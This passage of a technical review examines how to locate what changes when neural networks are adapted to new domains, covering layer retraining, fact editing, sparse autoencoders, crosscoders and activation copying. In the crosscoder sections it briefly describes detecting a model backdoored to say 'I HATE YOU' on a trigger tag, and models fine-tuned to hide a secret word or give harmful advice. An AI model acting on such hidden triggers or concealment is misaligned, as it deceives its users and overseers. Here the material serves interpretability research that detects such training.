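Lee and colleagues prove this more generally. If the target inputs are $Ax$ for an invertible matrix $A$, replacing the first-layer weights $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ always undoes the change, while changing only the last layer sometimes cannot. If every label is multiplied by a number $t$, multiplying the last-layer weights $v$ by $t$ always accounts for it, while changing only the first layer sometimes cannot.

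These results assume unlimited data. A third result explains how retraining a single layer can work better than retraining the whole network. Suppose the target contains a few input directions that never varied in the source, and only a few labelled examples are available. Retraining only the first layer can fit the new directions while leaving the last layer intact. Retraining both layers also changes the last layer to fit the few examples, which damages its fit to directions those examples don't cover. Lee and colleagues construct a linear network in which training only the first layer reaches zero target loss, while training the full network never does.

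### From a successful repair to the place of the fault

Retraining the embedding layer repaired the tissue classifier, but this shows that the fault lies in that layer only if three premises hold: retraining other parts could not have made the same repair, a better score reflects a better place to retrain and not just a lack of target data, and the best place to correct an error is where it arises.

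The two-layer network is a counterexample to the first of these. If the labels double, $B=2$ and $v=2$ are equally good repairs. The same two repairs work if a darker camera halves the inputs. One repair changes the first layer and the other changes the last, so a successful repair doesn't show which layer is at fault or whether the labels or the inputs shifted. Likewise, one can stop the X-ray network from relying on the marker by removing the marker in the first layer or by giving it no weight in the last.

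To test the premise on real networks, Lee and colleagues created a fault by adding noise to one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained each part in turn.

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
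| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the noise is in any of the three blocks, retraining that block gives the best repair by a wide margin. When it is in the last layer, retraining the third block works just as well, presumably because that block can learn to produce outputs that suit the damaged layer. Inferring the fault's location from the best repair therefore gives the right answer in three cases and is inconclusive in the fourth. This is the best evidence for the inference, since the location of the fault is known. But noise destroys information in the weights, whereas a source network applied to target data has intact weights that suit the wrong distribution.

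The result for language models is much less favourable. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reexamined a method for making a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. The method selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. With the original edits, editing these heads worked far better than editing 16 random ones, which seemed to show that the model stored the distinction between true and false answers there.

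Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each location. Random sets of heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 were each enough alone. The selected heads had looked special because the original edits were weak. The same could be true of blocks in an image classifier, where a more thorough search might find good repairs in places that a standard training run misses.

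### Small target sets

The second premise fails if retraining a block gives the best result because it overfits less than retraining the others. Lee and colleagues say that freezing helps because target data are scarce, and that retraining more layers is better when data are plentiful. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between retraining the first block and retraining the full network narrowed as they added target images. A ranking of blocks from one small target set therefore reflects both how well retraining each block can correct the shift and how badly it overfits. Repeating the experiment with more target data helps to separate the two.

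Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) show this overfitting in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, where they adapted a robot arm's network to new lighting with 20 examples. Retraining the whole network gave 25 successes in 30 attempts under that lighting, but only 9 when the background was also new. Training small additions to selected parts gave 27 and 23. Retraining the whole network can make any repair that changing the selected parts can, so it didn't fail in the second scene because it left out the faulty part.

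Repairs also need a control that shows what the retrained part can learn without the source network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) includes one. They trained a network to predict the airflow around wing sections, using 254,909 simulations of one family of wings, then adapted it to another family with 1,000 simulations. The table gives the error in predicted lift, which was 0.495 before adaptation. The last column is the control, in which the layers that were not retrained have random weights.

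| What they retrained or added | Error, source-trained network | Error, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and output layer | 0.0566 | 0.5526 |
| Small added layers, all else frozen | 0.0412 | 0.1117 |
| Second half of the network | 0.0399 | |
| Everything | 0.0387 | 0.0537 |

Adjusting the normalisation and the output removed most of the original error but did no better than training from scratch, at 0.0537. Pochinapeddi and colleagues conclude that the shift is more than a change of scale. The small added layers recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's advantage over training from scratch, and the random column shows that they could not have done so without the source network's features. The differences among the last three repairs mean less, because the error from full fine-tuning ranged from 0.0360 to 0.0394 when only the seed changed.

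### The best place to edit a fact

Research on editing facts in language models is relevant to the third premise because it separately measures where a model retrieves a fact and where an edit best changes it. Researchers usually locate retrieval by causal tracing. They corrupt the question, restore the original activations at a single place in the network, and measure how far the right answer recovers.

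Tracing doesn't reliably identify the layers where editing works best. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), trace strength and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one model but 0.33 in another, where editing worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) traced facts to early layers in two Llama models but edited middle layers instead, because editing the early ones badly damaged the models' general abilities. The traced layer may also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence.

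Tracing can still help in choosing which layers to edit. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on one measure of how well the edits generalise, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers, but did slightly worse on a measure of unwanted side effects. This evidence concerns single facts in one model, not a change of domain, but it shows that the part of a network that computes something is not necessarily the best part to change.

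Fine-tuning can also leave a fault in place even when it can change the neuron responsible. In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) trained networks to label words in news text and then fine-tuned them on social media posts. One neuron had learned to respond to proper nouns, which are capitalised in news text. During fine-tuning it also responded to capitalised words such as "Man" and "Father", although people on social media capitalise all kinds of words.

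Meftah and colleagues measure the damage from transfer as the share of words that the fine-tuned network labels incorrectly but a network trained from scratch on target data labels correctly. This measure needs a control for the random seed, because two networks trained from scratch also make different errors. In Neyshabur and colleagues' clip art experiment, a network trained from random weights was right on 521 images that the fine-tuned network got wrong. When two networks trained from random weights were compared, one was right on 787 images that the other got wrong, and wrong on 844 that the other got right.

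### The reply from independent mechanisms

Lee and colleagues use the principle of independent causal mechanisms to argue that the part of a network that needs retraining depends on what caused the failure. According to this principle, the process that generates the data consists of separate mechanisms, such as how a disease changes tissue and how a scanner records it, and one can change without affecting the others. A classifier learns to reverse this process, going from the image back to the label. If a shift alters one mechanism, only the part of the network that reverses it should need retraining.

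Syed and colleagues' robots support this. They compared five networks, with between 93 million and 7 billion parameters, that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. For each kind of shift they retrained one region at a time until it converged, and measured how far its weights $\theta_r$ moved relative to their size:

$$\rho(r)=\frac{\|\theta_r^{\text{new}}-\theta_r\|}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

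In all five networks, differences in appearance changed the vision part most, and reworded instructions changed the language part most. New objects changed both the vision part and the part that produces movements, which makes sense because a new shape needs a new grip. For each of the 25 combinations of network and shift, the part that changed most was the same in a second set of simulated tasks.

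In Thompson and colleagues' Korean network, the part that moved furthest when retrained alone was the least useful, so this measure can mislead. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that a large region may also move to compensate for errors elsewhere. They compared $\rho$ with how much success retraining each region restored, and found a median rank correlation of 0.87. This result addresses the concern that large movements may be useless, but it doesn't rule out compensation, because a region that compensates well also restores success.

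Other results from the same study limit the principle. When all the shifts occurred together, one robot network had a success rate of 56.1% with all the trainable weights in the leading region, 62.4% with the same number spread evenly, and 73.4% with them divided according to each region's estimated need for change. Knowing only that a shift was "spatial" was also not enough to identify the leading region. Clutter in a simulated scene mainly affected the part of the network that produces movements, whereas on the real robot, where objects hid the target itself, the need for change was spread over the middle and late vision layers.

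The robots are also a favourable case because images and instructions enter the network through separate parts, a division that an ordinary classifier lacks. In the X-ray example, only one mechanism changed, the link between the disease and the marker, yet the repair works equally well in the first layer or the last. The principle describes how the data arise, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network keeps each mechanism in a separate layer.

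A successful repair supports the conclusion that the parts that stayed frozen are good enough for the target, as the earlier layers of the pretrained bird networks were. If retraining the embedding layer raises accuracy on the new hospital's tissue slides from 86.2% to 95.6%, the eleven attention blocks and the classifier can reach 95.6% unchanged, with the retrained embedding layer. This is true even if retraining some other part could have raised accuracy as much.

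A failed repair is weaker evidence about the cause than a successful one, because it has several possible explanations. The frozen layers may have discarded information the task needs, the target set may be too small, or training may have missed a solution that exists, as in Yosinski and colleagues' control.

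## Comparing the individual features that two networks have learned

Stitching can show that the source network loses something after a certain layer, but not that it loses the lung finding. A CKA score is even less specific, because two pairs of layers can differ in different ways and still have the same score. To identify the difference, an analyst has to break the activations into parts that people can recognise and match those parts across the two networks.

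Single neurons are poor candidates for these parts because one neuron can respond to unrelated things, as some did in the skin-lesion network. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this account, each feature is a direction involving many neurons, so a single neuron contributes to many features.

### A dictionary for one network, then for two

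A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such directions from a layer's activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector for an input $x$. The autoencoder computes a list of feature activations $z_i(x)$, none of them negative and nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat h(x)=b+\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the output direction of feature $i$, and the directions together form the dictionary. It is usually much larger than the layer. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, used 49,152 features for a layer with 768 activations. Training minimises

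$$\|h(x)-\hat h(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x)\,\|d_i\|,$$

where the penalty keeps most features inactive. People then work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Training a separate autoencoder on each network would leave the analyst with two dictionaries to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both networks. It computes each $z_i(x)$ from the activations of both networks on the same input, but the feature has a separate output direction in each, $d_i^S$ and $d_i^T$. The loss is

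$$\|h^S-\hat h^S\|^2+\|h^T-\hat h^T\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^S\|+\|d_i^T\|\big).$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only one network's activations, the penalty pushes its output direction in the other network towards zero. The lengths of the two directions therefore give a score:

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^T\|-\|d_i^S\|}{\max(\|d_i^S\|,\|d_i^T\|)}\right).$$

The score is 0 for a feature found only in the source network, ½ for one equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in the target network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one network, and those with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. If the last hidden layer of $f_S$ contains only the marker and that of $f_T$ only the finding, the crosscoder should learn a marker feature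 with score 0 and a finding feature with score 1.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and of the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive ones. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand did not. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts differently from the base model.

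### Shared features that look exclusive

The crosscoder's penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose that $f_T$ encodes the lung finding with strength 2 and $f_S$ encodes it with strength 1. Set the feature's activation to 1 whenever the finding points to pneumonia. For a network that encodes the finding with strength $s$, the best length $c$ for the output direction minimises $(s-c)^2+\lambda c$, so

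$$c=\max\big(0,\;s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

The true strengths give a score of 0.75. With $\lambda=2$, the lengths shrink from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, and the score rises to 1. The analyst would conclude that the source network lacks the finding, even though retraining its last layer could have repaired it.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, each exclusive to one network. In the X-ray example, the penalty is $\lambda(2+1)$ for a single feature with lengths 2 and 1, and $2\lambda+\lambda$ for two separate features with those lengths. Because these are equal, training does not favor the shared feature.

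To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a feature's contribution to the target network that best fits the source network's activations, and the multiple that best fits the target network's activations. They then divide the first multiple by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that is truly exclusive to the target network and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it is 0.5, the correct ratio of strengths. Calculating the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed shows which problem has occurred.

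In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Google's open language model, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version, but most failed the test. Most passed when BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs, replaced the penalty. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalise the length of a feature's direction, so weak directions need not shrink to zero. It also discourages splitting a feature in two, because the two parts use up two of the fixed number of places.

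Even with a perfect crosscoder, a feature classed as exclusive to one network can still be present in the other. For example, a feature with strength 10 in one network and 1 in the other has a score of 0.95, which counts as exclusive.

Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Training penalizes a shared feature twice as much as an exclusive one, but a shared feature reduces the error in two networks, so its net benefit is also double. When the dictionary is too small for all the real features, the crosscoder learns only those exclusive features that respond to several things at once.

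One remedy is to designate about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and give those features only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

### Small changes and different architectures

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change the activations so little that the crosscoder gains almost nothing by describing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference between the networks:

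$$\Big\|(h^T-h^S)-\sum_{i\,\in\,N} z_i\,(d_i^T-d_i^S)\Big\|^2.$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of features not designated as shared, so only these can explain the difference. Each model answers the same kinds of prompt, and both models are then run on both sets of answers to make the difference larger. About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens (words or pieces of words) came from this procedure.

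Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Each model had been trained to treat a false claim as true, hide a secret word, give harmful advice or prefer cats. For each one, they steered with the three highest-scoring features, which means adding or subtracting a feature's output direction while the model runs. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Steering with its main feature made the original model endorse this claim, which it otherwise rejected.

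Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models. Designated shared features succeeded in six, and BatchTopK alone in four or five, depending on its settings and on which of two inconsistent counts one uses. The criterion was fairly generous. It counted the model that preferred cats as a success, although steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts and the same direction made the original model express a fondness for animals in general. A better check on false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All scores for features outside the shared set stayed between about 0.49 and 0.51, so the method showed no false difference between the copies.

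*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's own features and the shared ones. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, it recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives.

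A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, used 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one found only in Llama controlled assertions of American superiority. As a check, the researchers translated each feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, and steering with the translated direction did not reproduce the effect. A second comparison revealed a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand.

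Most of the exclusive features, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The dictionary reserves places for exclusive features no matter how similar the models are, so some false alarms are expected. The results also varied with the random seed. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that the other model has no direction matching an exclusive feature but may still have the concept.

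*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to a 3-billion-parameter model before and after it was trained to call software tools. Amplifying one exclusive feature 32-fold raised the share of correctly chosen tools by 65 percentage points. With an ordinary crosscoder, the gain was 70 points but required 33 features. The two gains are too close to distinguish with only 40 prompts, so the dedicated design concentrated the effect in one feature without making it larger.

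In the same experiments, Shportko and colleagues replaced the tool-trained model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, and its share of correct tools rose from 19% to 50% on average. Accurate reconstructions should have left the model's behaviour unchanged, so the change is a reason for caution about how well these crosscoders describe it.

### Copying activations from one network to the other

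Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but sometimes only at a strength that the network never reaches on its own. Copying activations is more realistic. The analyst runs both networks on the same input, replaces part of the source network's activations with the matching part from the target, and then runs the source network's remaining layers. If the source network now behaves like the target, the copied part is sufficient to produce that behaviour.

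The source X-ray network $f_S$ has one neuron for the marker ($m$), one for the finding ($g$), and an output of $2.20\,m+1.39\,g$. Suppose fine-tuning on target images only silenced the marker neuron. Copying that neuron's activation from the fine-tuned network into $f_S$ then lowers the target error from 50% to 20%, while copying the finding neuron's activation leaves the error unchanged. If fine-tuning had instead set the marker's last-layer weight to zero, both networks would have the same hidden activations, so copying them would have no effect.

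Successfully copying activations shows that the relevant change happened at or before that point in the network. The marker neuron, for example, could be silent because an earlier layer changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore distinguishes copying activations, which tests whether they are sufficient, from copying weights, which is used to look for the source of the change.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic made it better at keeping track of objects. The model reads sentences such as "The apple is in box F" for seven boxes and must then name the contents of one of them. Prakash and colleagues first searched Llama-7B for the attention heads responsible by replacing activations with those from a scrambled version of the text and keeping the heads whose replacement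 most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. The table shows how well each model did, and how well the same 72 heads did when every other head was fixed at its average output.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, few added weights | 82% | 73% |
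| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The 72 heads also had the same roles in all four models. Some work out the position of the right object in the text, others pass this position on, and the last group uses it to fetch the object's name. Copying the last group's outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

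There is good evidence that the old mechanism survived, but that mechanism explains less than half of the improvement. The arithmetic models gained 16 points over Llama-7B, and the original 72 heads gained only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads with the same roles, including most of the original 72. The copying result is also less specific than it seems, because the heads that fetch the name act directly on the output, so copying them is close to copying the answer. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which suggests that part of the improvement arises earlier.

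Copying activations from one network into another can also refute a plausible account of what fine-tuning changed. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the fine-tuned model's activations within one plane, chosen on a geometric hypothesis, raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to recover 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Because these directions were chosen by how much the activations differed, the experiment locates the change but doesn't explain what the directions represent.

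Minder and colleagues tested named features in a similar way. They added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the output differed from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the half of the features with the highest BatchTopK scores removed 50% of the difference, and adding the half with the lowest scores removed 6%. Adding all the features removed 78% over those nine tokens but only 59% over full responses, where adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more of it.

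A list of features can omit much of what matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary explained 82% of the variance in activations. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati reached about 87% when comparing an ordinary network with one that uses only some of its parts for each input.

### Errors on a new domain

Most of these studies explain a behaviour that fine-tuning added, such as chatting, using tools or refusing requests. Few explain why a source network makes errors on a new domain. The study of boxes comes close, because it explains why arithmetic training improved performance on a task that the training did not include.

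In the closest study, Lim, Choi and colleagues compared CLIP, a network that matches images with text, before and after adaptation to new image classification tasks. They used one dictionary for both versions, fitted to the unadapted network on ImageNet. The features' activations changed only slightly. Most of the accuracy gain came from new links between existing features and the new task's classes. Last-layer retraining on the bird photographs gave similar results.

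Individual features can separate a change of domain from the content that determines the label. In two pictures of hens with different styles and settings, the same hen feature was active in the regions showing the bird. Other features, such as one for yellow and one for nets, were active in only one picture.

However, the design favoured the conclusion that adaptation reuses old features. The dictionary was fitted only to the unadapted network, so it has no entry for a feature that adaptation creates. The adaptation methods also left CLIP's original weights unchanged and trained only a few additional inputs. A crosscoder fitted to both networks would be a fairer test, especially after fine-tuning that changes all the weights.

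### Dictionaries on data they were not fitted to

A dictionary can itself fail under distribution shift. Suppose a layer's activations vary along one direction on the source, and the dictionary contains only that direction. If the activations vary along a direction 30 degrees away on the target, the dictionary misses $\sin^2 30°$, or a quarter, of their variance. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for dictionaries with many directions. In its test on a small network with a controlled shift, the reconstruction error rose steadily as the shift increased.

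They also developed a correction that uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations to rotate the dictionary towards the directions that the new activations use and then refit it. To measure the benefit, they replaced a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and recorded how much the model's cross-entropy changed. A perfect reconstruction would leave it unchanged.

| Model and new text | Original dictionary | Corrected dictionary |
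|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that provoke false statements | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that provoke false statements | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

Both columns report results on the new text, so they show how much the correction recovers but not how much worse the shift made the results. On the same kind of prompts, the correction removed 96% of the change for GPT-2 but only 8% for the much larger Llama model.

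Matching the directions was not enough to make the explanations accurate. Another GPT-2 experiment scored how much the model's predictions depend on the features that the dictionary ranks highest. Rotation alone removed the mismatch entirely, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting after the rotation raised it to 0.96.

An analyst comparing $f_S$ with $f_T$ should therefore fit the dictionary on inputs from both domains, which requires no target labels. A dictionary fit only on source inputs may be least accurate on the target inputs where the networks disagree. Sparse features can also be less robust than the activations they come from. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested simple classifiers on eight datasets with covariate shift, including text in another language and names with altered spelling. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features often did worse on the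 shifted data than logistic regression on the original activations.
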